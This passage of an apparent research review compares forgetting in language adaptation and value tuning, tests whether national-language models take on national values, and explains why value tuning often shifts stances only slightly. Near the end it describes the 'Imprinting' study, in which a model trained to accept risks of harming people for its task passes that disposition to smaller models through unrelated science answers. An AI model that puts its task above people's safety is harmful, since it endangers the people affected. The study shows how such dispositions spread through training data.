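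One result from Chen and colleagues fits poorly with the drift account. They fine-tuned each starting model on its own correct answers to the training prompts. In theory this dataset is ideal, because discarding the wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's original one. But Llama 3.2 1B still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on general knowledge. The likely reason is that a few saved answers per prompt represent the whole distribution poorly, and training on them repeatedly makes the model too certain of those wordings. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they generated fresh answers at the start of every pass through the data.

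A value-tuning project could do the same by sampling several replies to each question, keeping those that express the intended view, training on them once, and sampling again. If the starting model gives the intended view in 20% of its replies, a model that always gives it must diverge from the starting model by at least log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats per reply. If the view appears in one reply in 10,000, the minimum is only 9.2 nats, but finding one usable example takes about 10,000 attempts. The project would then probably have to write examples itself or prompt the model to take the view.

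### How well drift predicts forgetting

The relationship between drift and forgetting gets weaker as the experiments become more realistic:

| Experiment | Strength of the relationship |
|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, small image network | R² of 0.96 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | R² of 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues, two small language models | correlation of 0.52 |

Lambert's textbook gives 0.96 without mentioning that this figure comes from the image network. The fit for the language models is still close, at 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their measurements.

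Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting across 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three training methods, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning had the least drift and the least forgetting on every task, which fits the general pattern, but the pattern often fails within supervised fine-tuning. For example, Llama 3.2 1B drifted less when it trained on its own general-knowledge answers than when it trained on a larger model's (39.3 compared with 48.4), but it forgot more (34.6 points compared with 28.9).

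Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 14 points with a drift of 3.0 on general knowledge, but only 0.9 points with a drift of 34.9 on Countdown. Drift figures for Countdown run as high as 1,255, probably because they are totals for whole replies, which inflates the figures for long replies. Using the logarithm of drift reduces Countdown's influence and raises the correlation to about 0.6.

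The experiment closest to language adaptation supports the drift account least. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained instruction-tuned models to predict the next token of documents, as in continued pretraining. After one pass through a set of 5,000 invented news passages, Qwen2.5 7B had lost 14.9 points on following instructions and 25.4 on mathematics. They also correlated drift with forgetting across training methods, for two models, two document sets and two skills. The eight correlations ranged from +0.54 to −0.55. Each rests on only six runs, so each is weak evidence alone, but if drift strongly predicted forgetting, all eight should have been positive.

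Penalizing drift during training doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, it prevented forgetting in some cases and hardly helped in others. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from reinforcement learning and in most cases saw no more forgetting than before. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that drift in a model's outputs doesn't fully predict what it forgets. In that study, supervised fine-tuning taught a 3-billion-weight model the new task faster than reinforcement learning did, but it disrupted more of the circuits behind the model's existing skills.

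Drift is only a rough guide to how much a model forgets. It distinguishes gentle training from aggressive training fairly well, but it can't rank two similarly aggressive recipes.

### A changed opinion compared with a new language

Even a rough guide is enough to show why value tuning can be so much cheaper than language adaptation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a contested moral question with probability 0.8, and tuning reduces this to 0.2. The divergence on that one token is

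$$0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

The model now usually gives the opposite answer. If its reply is 100 tokens long and the last 99 are what the starting model would have written after the same first word, the average divergence from the starting model is about 0.008 nats per token. The assumption about those 99 tokens is reasonable for many contested questions, because a competent model can already argue either side.

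Now suppose that training on a new language raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.3 to 0.5, and that all the other tokens keep their relative odds. The divergence is only 0.087 nats, but it occurs on every token, so over 100 tokens it adds up to 8.7 nats, ten times the divergence from the reversed opinion.

Real language training can move a model much further than that. In Elhady and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, the fall in perplexity on Basque text equals a drop in loss of almost 2 nats per token. If the trained model's predictions are close to how Basque text continues, its drift from the starting model is also about 2 nats per token, more than 200 times the figure for the changed opinion.

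*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics and found that helpfulness fell consistently once drift reached about 0.3 per token. This threshold may differ for other tasks and models, but the drift from changing the opinion was far below it, and the drift from the Basque training was far above it.

This calculation doesn't include the number of examples. A thousand examples produce the same drift as a hundred thousand if both leave the probability at 0.2. More data may make the change more reliable or push the probability down to 0.001, but the drift depends on the final probability.

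The style of the examples can easily cause more drift than the opinion in them. If the tuning data also teach a new tone or layout that adds 0.05 nats to each of the other 99 tokens, the extra drift is about 5 nats, six times that of the reversed answer. That fits Adilazuarda and colleagues' experiment, where the cultural adapters that caused forgetting had picked up a new layout from a few dozen scenarios. A project can avoid most of this drift by having the starting model write or rephrase the examples in its own style, though Padmanabhan and colleagues found that rephrasing did not reliably reduce forgetting when the aim was to teach new facts.

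The average drift per token can also hide a concentrated change. A model that learns to say "no" to one moral question might start saying "no" to other questions, including factual ones, but its drift on the training prompts would be the same whether or not it did.

### What drift on the new text leaves out

Drift on the new language can't explain why, among Elhady and colleagues' models, only the one trained without English did badly on the pattern test. The versions trained with and without English predicted Basque about equally well, so by the same reasoning both had drifted by about 1.9 nats per token.

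*Forgetting in Language Models* reports a more controlled case. Very small models, with 6 million weights, learned English and then trained on Spanish at different learning rates until they had all learned it equally well, as measured by loss. Those with a lower learning rate had forgotten less English. With replay, the models could use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. Text generated by the models themselves could also replace the original data, which is useful to anyone adapting a model whose training data are secret.

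**Learning rate.** Some of the forgetting in published experiments probably comes from learning rates higher than necessary. With a lower rate, Qwen2.5 7B kept 82% of its gain from Padmanabhan and colleagues' news passages, while its loss on mathematics shrank from 25.4 points to 4.6. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that researchers often report forgetting under a single fixed recipe, or choose the learning rate only for performance on the new task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a rate ten times lower also reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same level on the new task, even with five times as many passes.

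The starting model may also affect how much is forgotten at a given learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that low rates preserve a model's existing features, and that models with very long pretraining are more prone to forgetting. Results on model size are mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization*, larger models kept more of their helpfulness and safety at the same amount of drift. But when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry, all three sizes had to lose about the same amount of prior ability to learn the new task well.

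**LoRA rank.** A low rank limits both learning and forgetting. After eight passes through Biderman and colleagues' programming questions, the score on tests of earlier abilities was 0.646 with rank 16, 0.552 with rank 256 and 0.446 with full fine-tuning. In instruction tuning, LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning while forgetting much less. With rank 256, the model reached its best programming score after four passes, when its score on earlier abilities was 0.631. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to match that programming score, and by then its score on earlier abilities had fallen to 0.446. In mathematics, however, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

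LoRA was much less useful for continued pretraining. Even with rank 256, it needed 20 billion tokens of code to learn about as much as full fine-tuning learned from 4 billion. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings allow. Learning a language may well require similarly high-rank changes, which would explain why LoRA protected Llama's old skills in the Basque experiment but taught it so little Basque. Changing some of a model's opinions probably requires changes of much lower rank.

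Forgetting depends partly on vocabulary. New-language text leaves out most of the words a model used before, and Han and colleagues showed how training on it makes those words steadily less likely. Value tuning in English, or in any language the model already handles well, mostly avoids this problem. It could return if a project tunes values only in a language with its own script.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models first lose the skills they gained in post-training. The more post-training had improved a skill, the more the model later lost, with a correlation between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of their four models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. Training on plain documents seems to return a model towards its state before post-training, which is why instruction following and mathematics decline most, while general knowledge often survives. Ng and colleagues saw the same pattern when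 they trained SEA-LION on Southeast Asian text, as did Yamaguchi and colleagues when they trained OLMo on five new languages.

The causes therefore carry different weight in the two kinds of training:

| Cause of forgetting | Language adaptation | Value tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in predictions | large and on nearly every token | can be small, unless the examples also teach a new style |
| Missing vocabulary | serious, especially with a new script | minor in a language the model knows well |
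| Repeated passes | usually few, since there is more text | often several, over a small and uniform dataset |
| Source of the text | people or other models | can be the model itself |
| Low-rank LoRA | limits learning too much | often sufficient |
| Replay | usually necessary | a modest share of general instructions may be enough |

Language adaptation has to change a model's predictions a great deal, because its purpose is to make the model predict new text. Developers can only steer the damage away from the skills they want to keep. In value tuning, most of the change is avoidable, and when a model forgets a lot, the examples were usually repetitive, badly formatted or very unlike anything the model would have written.

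### The missing experiment

That comparison combines results from different models, tasks and measures. No published study seems to have tested whether drift predicts forgetting equally well in language adaptation and in value tuning of the same model. Shenfeld and colleagues studied tasks with checkable answers, as did Chen and colleagues. Padmanabhan and colleagues used documents, but these were in English and about facts.

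A suitable experiment would start with one instruction-tuned model, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers would train some copies on a new language, varying the amount of text, the learning rate and the share of English. They would tune other copies on contested values, varying the number of examples and passes and whether the model wrote the answers itself. The two groups need to overlap in how far they drift from the original model, so the design should include very light language training and deliberately heavy value tuning. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether language training causes more forgetting because it changes the model more or because it teaches a language.

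Each value-tuned copy would also need a control trained on answers in the same format but with the starting model's own opinions. The difference between the two would be the effect of the values themselves. The researchers would measure drift per token on both the new training prompts and ordinary English text, since replay may reduce drift on the English text without affecting drift on the prompts. To measure forgetting, they should count individual answers lost and gained, as Harmon and colleagues do, and record the loss on general text. Thede and colleagues use both loss and task scores in their work on German and legal text.

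If drift determines forgetting, all the copies will fall on a single curve, and a copy trained on some Kazakh will have forgotten about as much as one trained to express different views on divorce, provided both have drifted by the same number of nats. If the language copies lie above the curve, missing vocabulary or something else specific to new languages is adding to the forgetting. Short training runs should be enough for the experiment, since Yamaguchi and colleagues' short runs produced clear losses in English.

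## Do models adapted to a national language take on national values?

A model can learn a national language well without taking on the values of the people who speak it. In the best-studied case, none of the models built for Indian users leaned clearly towards Indian opinion, and several had less knowledge of India than the models they were adapted from.

This question matters because heavy training on local text could itself give a model local values. If it did, changing a model's values would mean accepting the loss of abilities that comes with language adaptation, and it would matter much less that separate value tuning causes little such loss.

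### Why local text might carry local values

To predict Hindi articles about marriage well, a model has to learn what Hindi writers tend to think about marriage. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2024, when he urged governments to build national AI because it "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote him in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* and find the same assumption behind many national projects.

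The argument can fail in two ways. Text in a language may not come from the people who speak it, since a lot of training data is machine-translated English. And a model may learn what is normal in a country but not use it when someone writes in that country's language without mentioning the country. For example, pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", or "green" if the question mentions Japan.

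In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions about Turkey, Russia, France and Bengali-speaking countries, such as which of two names is more common locally. Most models scored at least 10 percentage points higher when asked in English with the country named than when asked in the local language without it. For one model in Bengali, the difference was 68 points. The models had the local knowledge but often didn't use it when the language was the only cue.

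### Indian models on a map of values

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models with six global ones, including the models that several of the Indian ones were adapted from. An earlier version of the paper did not include Sarvam-M, the largest of the six Indian models and the one with the most knowledge of India.

Their first test uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten questions from the World Values Survey to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression. Each country is a point on the map, and a model becomes a point by answering the same questions. Its distance from India is

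$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{India}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{India}})^2}$$

where x and y are the positions on the two scales.

With an ordinary prompt, all six Indian models were farther from Indian values than the average American is. Some other prompts brought Sarvam-M closer to them than the average American is, but its starting model, Mistral 3.1 24B, was closer still.

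This result doesn't show that the models hold American values, because a distance doesn't indicate direction. If India were at 0 on one scale and the United States at 2, a model at −3 would be 3 points from India, farther than the United States is, but 5 points from the United States.

### Questions on which Indians and Americans disagree

The second test does measure direction. Agarwal and colleagues took 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indian and American opinion differs, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people in each country who chose them. The raw score is

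$$\text{gap} = \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})$$

where Sim is higher the more alike two sets of answers are. They then normalized the gap to put it on a common scale, where a negative score means a lean towards the United States and a positive one a lean towards India.

Sarvam-M leaned 22% towards the United States. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.44 to Indians' answers and 0.55 to Americans', a gap of −0.11. Indians and Americans have an average similarity of 0.48 on these questions, so if identical answers score 1, a model that matched Indian opinion perfectly would have a gap of 1 − 0.48, or 0.52. Sarvam-M's gap was about a fifth of that size, in the American direction. Three other Indian models had gaps close to zero, and none of the six leaned significantly towards India.

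Agarwal and colleagues also tested factual knowledge of the two countries. These are the results for the four Indian models that they compared with a starting model:

| Starting model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
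| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Similarity to Indian opinion (the first column of scores) rose in all four pairs, and three of these models, along with Nanda, another Indian model, were closer to Indian opinion than Americans are. Similarity to American opinion also rose in all four pairs, so the increase in similarity to Indian opinion may not be evidence that local text carries local values.

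A likely reason is that the adapted models spread their answers more evenly. Suppose 80% of Indians and 20% of Americans answer yes to a question. The two groups' answers have a simple overlap of 40%. A model that gives yes and no equal probability overlaps 70% with each group, so it seems closer to Indians than Americans are, even though it favors neither answer.

The models that look most Indian in the opinion test may be the ones with the least definite answers. The models' results on another test fit this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues asked models whether someone's behaviour in a short scene was acceptable, and in the easiest version the prompt stated the relevant rule of etiquette. Guessing would get a third of the answers right. The four Indian models closest to Indian opinion scored only 39% to 43% on the Indian scenes, while Sarvam-M scored 64%.

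### What adaptation did to knowledge of India

Three of the four adapted models answered fewer questions about India correctly than their starting models. The test has only 46 such questions, so Sarvam-M's drop and Aryabhatta's gain each amount to about one question, and Gajendra's drop to about six. The test is too small to show that Sarvam-M forgot anything about India, but there is no sign in the results that training for India taught the models much about the country.

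Sarvam-M's results on etiquette are more worrying. When the prompt named India but didn't state the etiquette rule, Mistral 3.1 judged 61% of the Indian scenes correctly and Sarvam-M only 35%, which is close to guessing. In one scene that Mistral judged correctly and Sarvam-M didn't, Emily passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Even when the prompt stated the rule, Sarvam-M scored 14 points lower than Mistral. That version requires no knowledge of India, so part of the loss must be in a more general ability, such as applying a rule or answering in the required form.

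Indian developers often started with a version of the starting model without instruction tuning, but Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with the instruction-tuned version. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how well each company did its instruction tuning.

Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. The pieces written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for textual similarity to those written alone, compared with 0.559 for those written with GPT-4o.

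Of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures, 92% weren't Indian. It suggested pizza and sushi, and a barbecue for someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, its first suggestions were always Indian, but the descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as spices that "tell a story".

### National models in other countries

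Local models outside India can also fail to stand out. Chae and colleagues compared ten models on questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, covering the society, history and culture of six countries. The questions test the claim that a national model understands its own country best, but they measure knowledge, so they can't show whether a model holds a country's values.

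The local model beat GPT-4o only on the questions about China, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85.3% and GPT-4o scored 81.7%. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 87.6% and HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 71.7%. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o beat the Thai model Typhoon by almost 27 points. A Nordic model developed in Sweden did much worse on questions about Norway than GPT-4o and the largest French and Chinese models.

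Much of this is probably due to model size. The Thai and Nordic models have 8 billion weights and the French one has 123 billion. HyperClovaX did much better on Korea than the large French and Chinese models, which scored about 57% and 56%, so local training may well have helped. But size can't explain why Qwen2-7B, the smallest model in the comparison, came within a point or two of the other small models on questions about those models' own countries.

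Chae and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases. This is stronger evidence against the idea than the Indian study, because those models had no English-language base model to inherit the biases from.

### Evidence that local data can help

Other researchers have found that local data does affect a model's answers. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) cites three studies in which training on text in a culture's main language improved a model's ability to give culturally fitting answers. It also cites DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model whose developers removed text reflecting American views from its training data. The model then scored lower on tests of agreement with American views, so the choice of training text can affect a model's stances.

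In their own experiment, they fine-tuned three models on general instructions in English, Dutch or Chinese, then asked them whether people in a given country would recognize a statement as a stereotype. The training reduced false alarms, but increasing the local data from 10,000 to 200,000 examples didn't steadily improve the results. The experiment was also a weak test of training on text that reflects how Dutch people think, because OpenAI's models had produced at least two of the three Dutch datasets as versions of English ones.

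In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) found that models reflect the values of the country where they were built. They collected 281 statements from an online debate site and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. The American models generally supported a ban on unpaid internships, for example, while the Chinese models tended to oppose one. The two groups of models differed in roughly the same way as surveyed Americans and Chinese people on all six of psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Changing the language of the prompt had little effect.

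The chance of all six differences going the right way would be 1 in 64 if the dimensions were independent coin tosses, but they aren't independent, because one statement can count towards several of them. Negru and colleagues also based this comparison only on statements where the two groups disagreed, which makes the models look more different than they are overall.

A larger problem is that the experiment can't show whether the Chinese models' values came from Chinese text, from the later tuning that shapes how a model answers contested questions, or from both. The Chinese companies controlled all of their models' training, including that tuning. Most national projects start with a foreign model and control much less. Even Krutrim-2, which Agarwal and colleagues believe an Indian company trained from scratch, was closer to American opinion (a similarity of 0.46) than to Indian opinion (0.35).

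### How far to trust survey scores

All these conclusions depend on whether a model's answers to survey-style questions measure anything stable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with 224 short scenarios, each offering two reasonable courses of action. Half contrast religious or traditional values with secular ones, and the other half contrast obedience with personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or favour freedom. The researchers gave the scenarios to 20 models, varying the topic and the model's role.

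Scores varied a great deal with both the model's role and the scenario's topic. Averaged over all the models, the score was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour, a difference of more than 22% of the scale with no change in training. The average score was 0.756 for scenarios about family and 0.549 for those about science.

The order of the models was more stable. Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately in each role and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. Leaving out a correction for ties, it is

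$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here n is the number of models and m is the number of rankings. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m if they are unrelated, which is 0.25 for four roles. W was 0.74 for obedience and freedom and 0.51 for religious and secular values.

Both are well above chance, but the second corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between any two rankings. Models at the extremes mostly stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, ranked first or second in every role on both scales. Models in the middle moved a lot. On obedience and freedom, the Russian model T-Lite ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another.

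A model that tends to agree with survey statements can also appear to hold a coherent set of values. Didenko and colleagues describe research by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, many of which include statements worded in opposite directions. People who agree with one statement tend to reject its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

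GYROval has a similar weakness. The secular or freer choice came second in more than 90% of the scenarios where the researchers could classify the options automatically, and they never reversed the order in the main experiment. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher whatever its values.

These problems weaken some of the Indian findings more than others. The claim that Americans are closer to Indian values than any Indian model is depends on exact positions on the map, and framing the questions differently could change those positions considerably. Comparing an Indian model with its starting model on the same questions is more reliable, because the framing is the same for both. But that comparison can also change if the two models respond differently to the framing.

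GYROval also gives little support to the idea that a model's values follow from where its developers are. Averaged over the four roles, the Russian-built models' scores ranged from about 0.58 to 0.73, within the American models' range of 0.55 to 0.84. Giving eleven of the models the same scenarios in Russian changed their scores by only about 0.03 on average, and the models whose scores changed most included both Russian and Chinese ones. But no people have taken the test, so it can't show how close any of these models is to Russian opinion.

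### Paying for the language without getting the values

The Indian results show that adapting a model to a language can reduce its capability without changing its values much. Aryabhatta lost more than 8 points on questions about the United States and Sarvam-M lost 5, but neither leaned significantly towards Indian opinion afterwards.

Local text might still change a model's values. Agarwal and colleagues blame the Indian results on a shortage of text written by Indians. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Indian languages and added only small amounts of original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. A translated answer about weddings may be in perfect Hindi and still describe an American wedding. Agarwal and colleagues think large amounts of untranslated text would work better, but they haven't tested this. A fair test would be to train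 two copies of one model on equal amounts of Hindi, one on translated text and the other on text by Indian writers, and compare their opinions as well as their losses.

Another possible reason the Indian projects failed to change their models' values is that they never really tried. Nanda's developers spoke of ushering in "a culturally-aware AI era", but developers of such models mostly test them on language tasks, and general instructions translated from English contain few examples of how Indians answer contested questions. If so, the results are weak evidence of how hard it is to give a model Indian values. Projects that target values directly, such as Muthugala and colleagues' work in Sri Lanka, are better evidence.

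## Why is value change often shallow even when it is cheap?

Value change is often shallow because the training data do little to shift a model's values. Many projects tune on general requests, answers written by foreign models, or survey replies. When researchers instead used about 9,500 pairs of answers that took clearly opposite sides, a small model that had been mostly neutral on abortion came to support or oppose it, depending on which answers they labelled as better.

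### Stances settle early

That experiment is part of Bhatia and colleagues' study of how a model's stances change during fine-tuning and preference tuning. They put their 550 questions on 11 contested topics, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries, to Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, at regular intervals during training. The change in a stance, which they call drift magnitude, is

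$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Here v_t(T)_s is the average probability of stance s (support, neutral or oppose) in the model's answers on topic T at checkpoint t, and t′ is a later checkpoint. If the average probability of support on immigration rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the drift is 0.2, and the drifts of the other two stances must add up to −0.2. A second measure, drift time, is the share of training that passes before a stance's probability gets close to its highest or lowest value.

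They fine-tuned each model on one of two public datasets. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca has about 47,000 generated by an older OpenAI model. After training on WildChat, Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, so nearly all of this change happened in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

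The datasets lean the same way as the models. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. People built these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up positions on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues checked these fine-tuned models for benchmark losses and found none. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures. They also started from base models, so gains from learning to answer in the right format could have hidden a small loss.

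The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in Gemini. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released versions. They behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team limits its claim to Gemini, and the tests concern safety rather than national values, but the findings suggest that early fine-tuning matters in much larger models too.

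### Preference pairs that take the same side

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, SimPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that uses a separate model to score answers. Most stances changed little. For instance, support for immigration rose by only 0.02 with DPO on UltraFeedback.

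To find out why, they measured how far apart the two answers in each pair were in stance:

$$\text{gap} = \lVert p(y_w) - p(y_l) \rVert_2$$

p(y) lists the probabilities that an answer supports, is neutral on or opposes the topic, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. If the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is 0.14. If one answer certainly supports immigration and the other certainly opposes it, the gap is 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a very small gap. Their answers differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, so DPO had almost nothing from which to learn a stance.

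Many of the prompts don't concern culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million texts and prompts, and found cultural content in 65% of a sample of web text for pretraining, 12% of a fine-tuning dataset, 18% of UltraFeedback and less than 1% of a reasoning dataset. These figures are rough because human labellers often disagreed about what counts as cultural, and the web sample gave small languages far more weight than they have online. Most of the cultural examples were about facts or only mentioned things like food and holidays, so the share that could teach a value must be smaller.

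For the test with a wider gap, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one as a strong supporter of the position in question and one as a strong opponent. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always the preferred one. The table shows how much support rose or fell in Llama 3 3B after its training on WildChat:

| Topic | Method | UltraFeedback pairs | Wide-gap pairs |
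|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 |

With DPO, the wider gap made a large difference on all three topics. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the opposing answer was preferred, opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 and opposition to immigration by 0.46. The prompts and answers were unchanged, so the labels alone determined which way the model moved.

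The other two methods fit the explanation less well. SimPO moved the model about as far on immigration and climate action with ordinary pairs as with wide-gap ones, and PPO moved it less with the wide-gap pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to how the methods work, since PPO penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model and SimPO stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of SimPO and PPO, which could account for much of the difference.

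A model's existing stance can also limit how far its values change. When Qwen3 4B was trained on pairs that favoured opposing climate action, its support fell by 0.37, but its opposition rose by only 0.08. Most of the lost support turned into neutral answers. A country that starts with a model whose views oppose its own might likewise end up with one that avoids the question.

A weak signal is still the best-supported explanation, because when the researchers changed the data, the stances changed too. They measured the stance of written answers on the topics used in training, so the results don't show that the new values affect other behaviour or last through later training. They also report no benchmark scores for the wide-gap runs. A few projects have started building local pairs, and *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes one such dataset,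 ArabPref.

### Answers from foreign models

Projects that lack local examples often translate an English dataset or have a foreign model write the answers, and both methods carry over the source's stances. For example, Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals typical of GPT-3.5, while only 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A Kazakh developer who fine-tuned a model on these conversations would import OpenAI's decisions about which questions to avoid.

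Inherited refusals can also change oddly in another language. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish made the models refuse less often when they answered as a local person, but more often when they answered as an outside observer. One would expect this if their safety training had been mostly in English.

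Fanar-1, an earlier model from Qatar's national project, provides a more direct test of borrowed data. Its developers continued pretraining Google's Gemma 2 9B on Arabic text, then did their own instruction tuning. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), it scored 3.35 out of 5 for culturally appropriate answers. When the researchers replaced the developers' instruction tuning with tuning on an Arabic translation of UltraChat, a general dataset, the score fell to 2.69. Google's tuned version of Gemma 2 9B scored 2.91, so without suitable tuning data the Arabic model did worse than Google's.

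The Arabic pretraining had some effect, since Fanar-1 still scored slightly higher than Gemma when both were tuned on UltraChat. UltraChat may also just be weaker than the dataset Fanar's developers used. But the general-purpose models' scores fell much less after the same swap, which suggests that Fanar-1 had lost something specifically cultural. The test covers appropriate behaviour rather than opinions on contested questions, so it supports the borrowed-data explanation better for manners and customs than for politics.

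Training a model on another model's answers can affect its behavior even when the answers have nothing to do with values. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when that served its task, and another to avoid the risk. Both then answered ordinary science questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. They fine-tuned smaller models on these answers and gave them scenarios in which an AI agent had to choose between its task and people's safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful choice 59% of the time after learning from the cautious version and 31% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

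About 2% of the tokens accounted for a good part of this effect. At these tokens, the two versions of the teacher would have picked different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those tokens out of training, the difference shrank by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers and after later preference tuning. But it was weaker and less regular with a Mistral teacher, and the researchers had deliberately made their two versions diverge. It isn't known whether a model's ordinary views on family or religion spread through its chemistry answers in the same way.

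If they do, projects face a trade-off, because having the starting model write the training examples should reduce forgetting but may also reinforce the views the project wants to change. Removing examples that express those views may not be enough, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that filtering unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

The alternative is to have people write the data. The developers of PLLuM, a family of Polish models, did this after finding many examples in existing open datasets too simple or unevenly spread across topics (*PLLuM*, 2025). *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) adds that tuning on machine-generated instructions can bring English conventions into Polish text. The Polish evidence is about language rather than values.

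Adapting borrowed data properly is also slow. For *CIDAR* (2024), an Arabic instruction dataset, reviewers corrected translated examples one at a time. A reviewer could localize a request for the best tourist sights in an American state by changing one word, but then had to rewrite the whole answer.

### Training on survey answers

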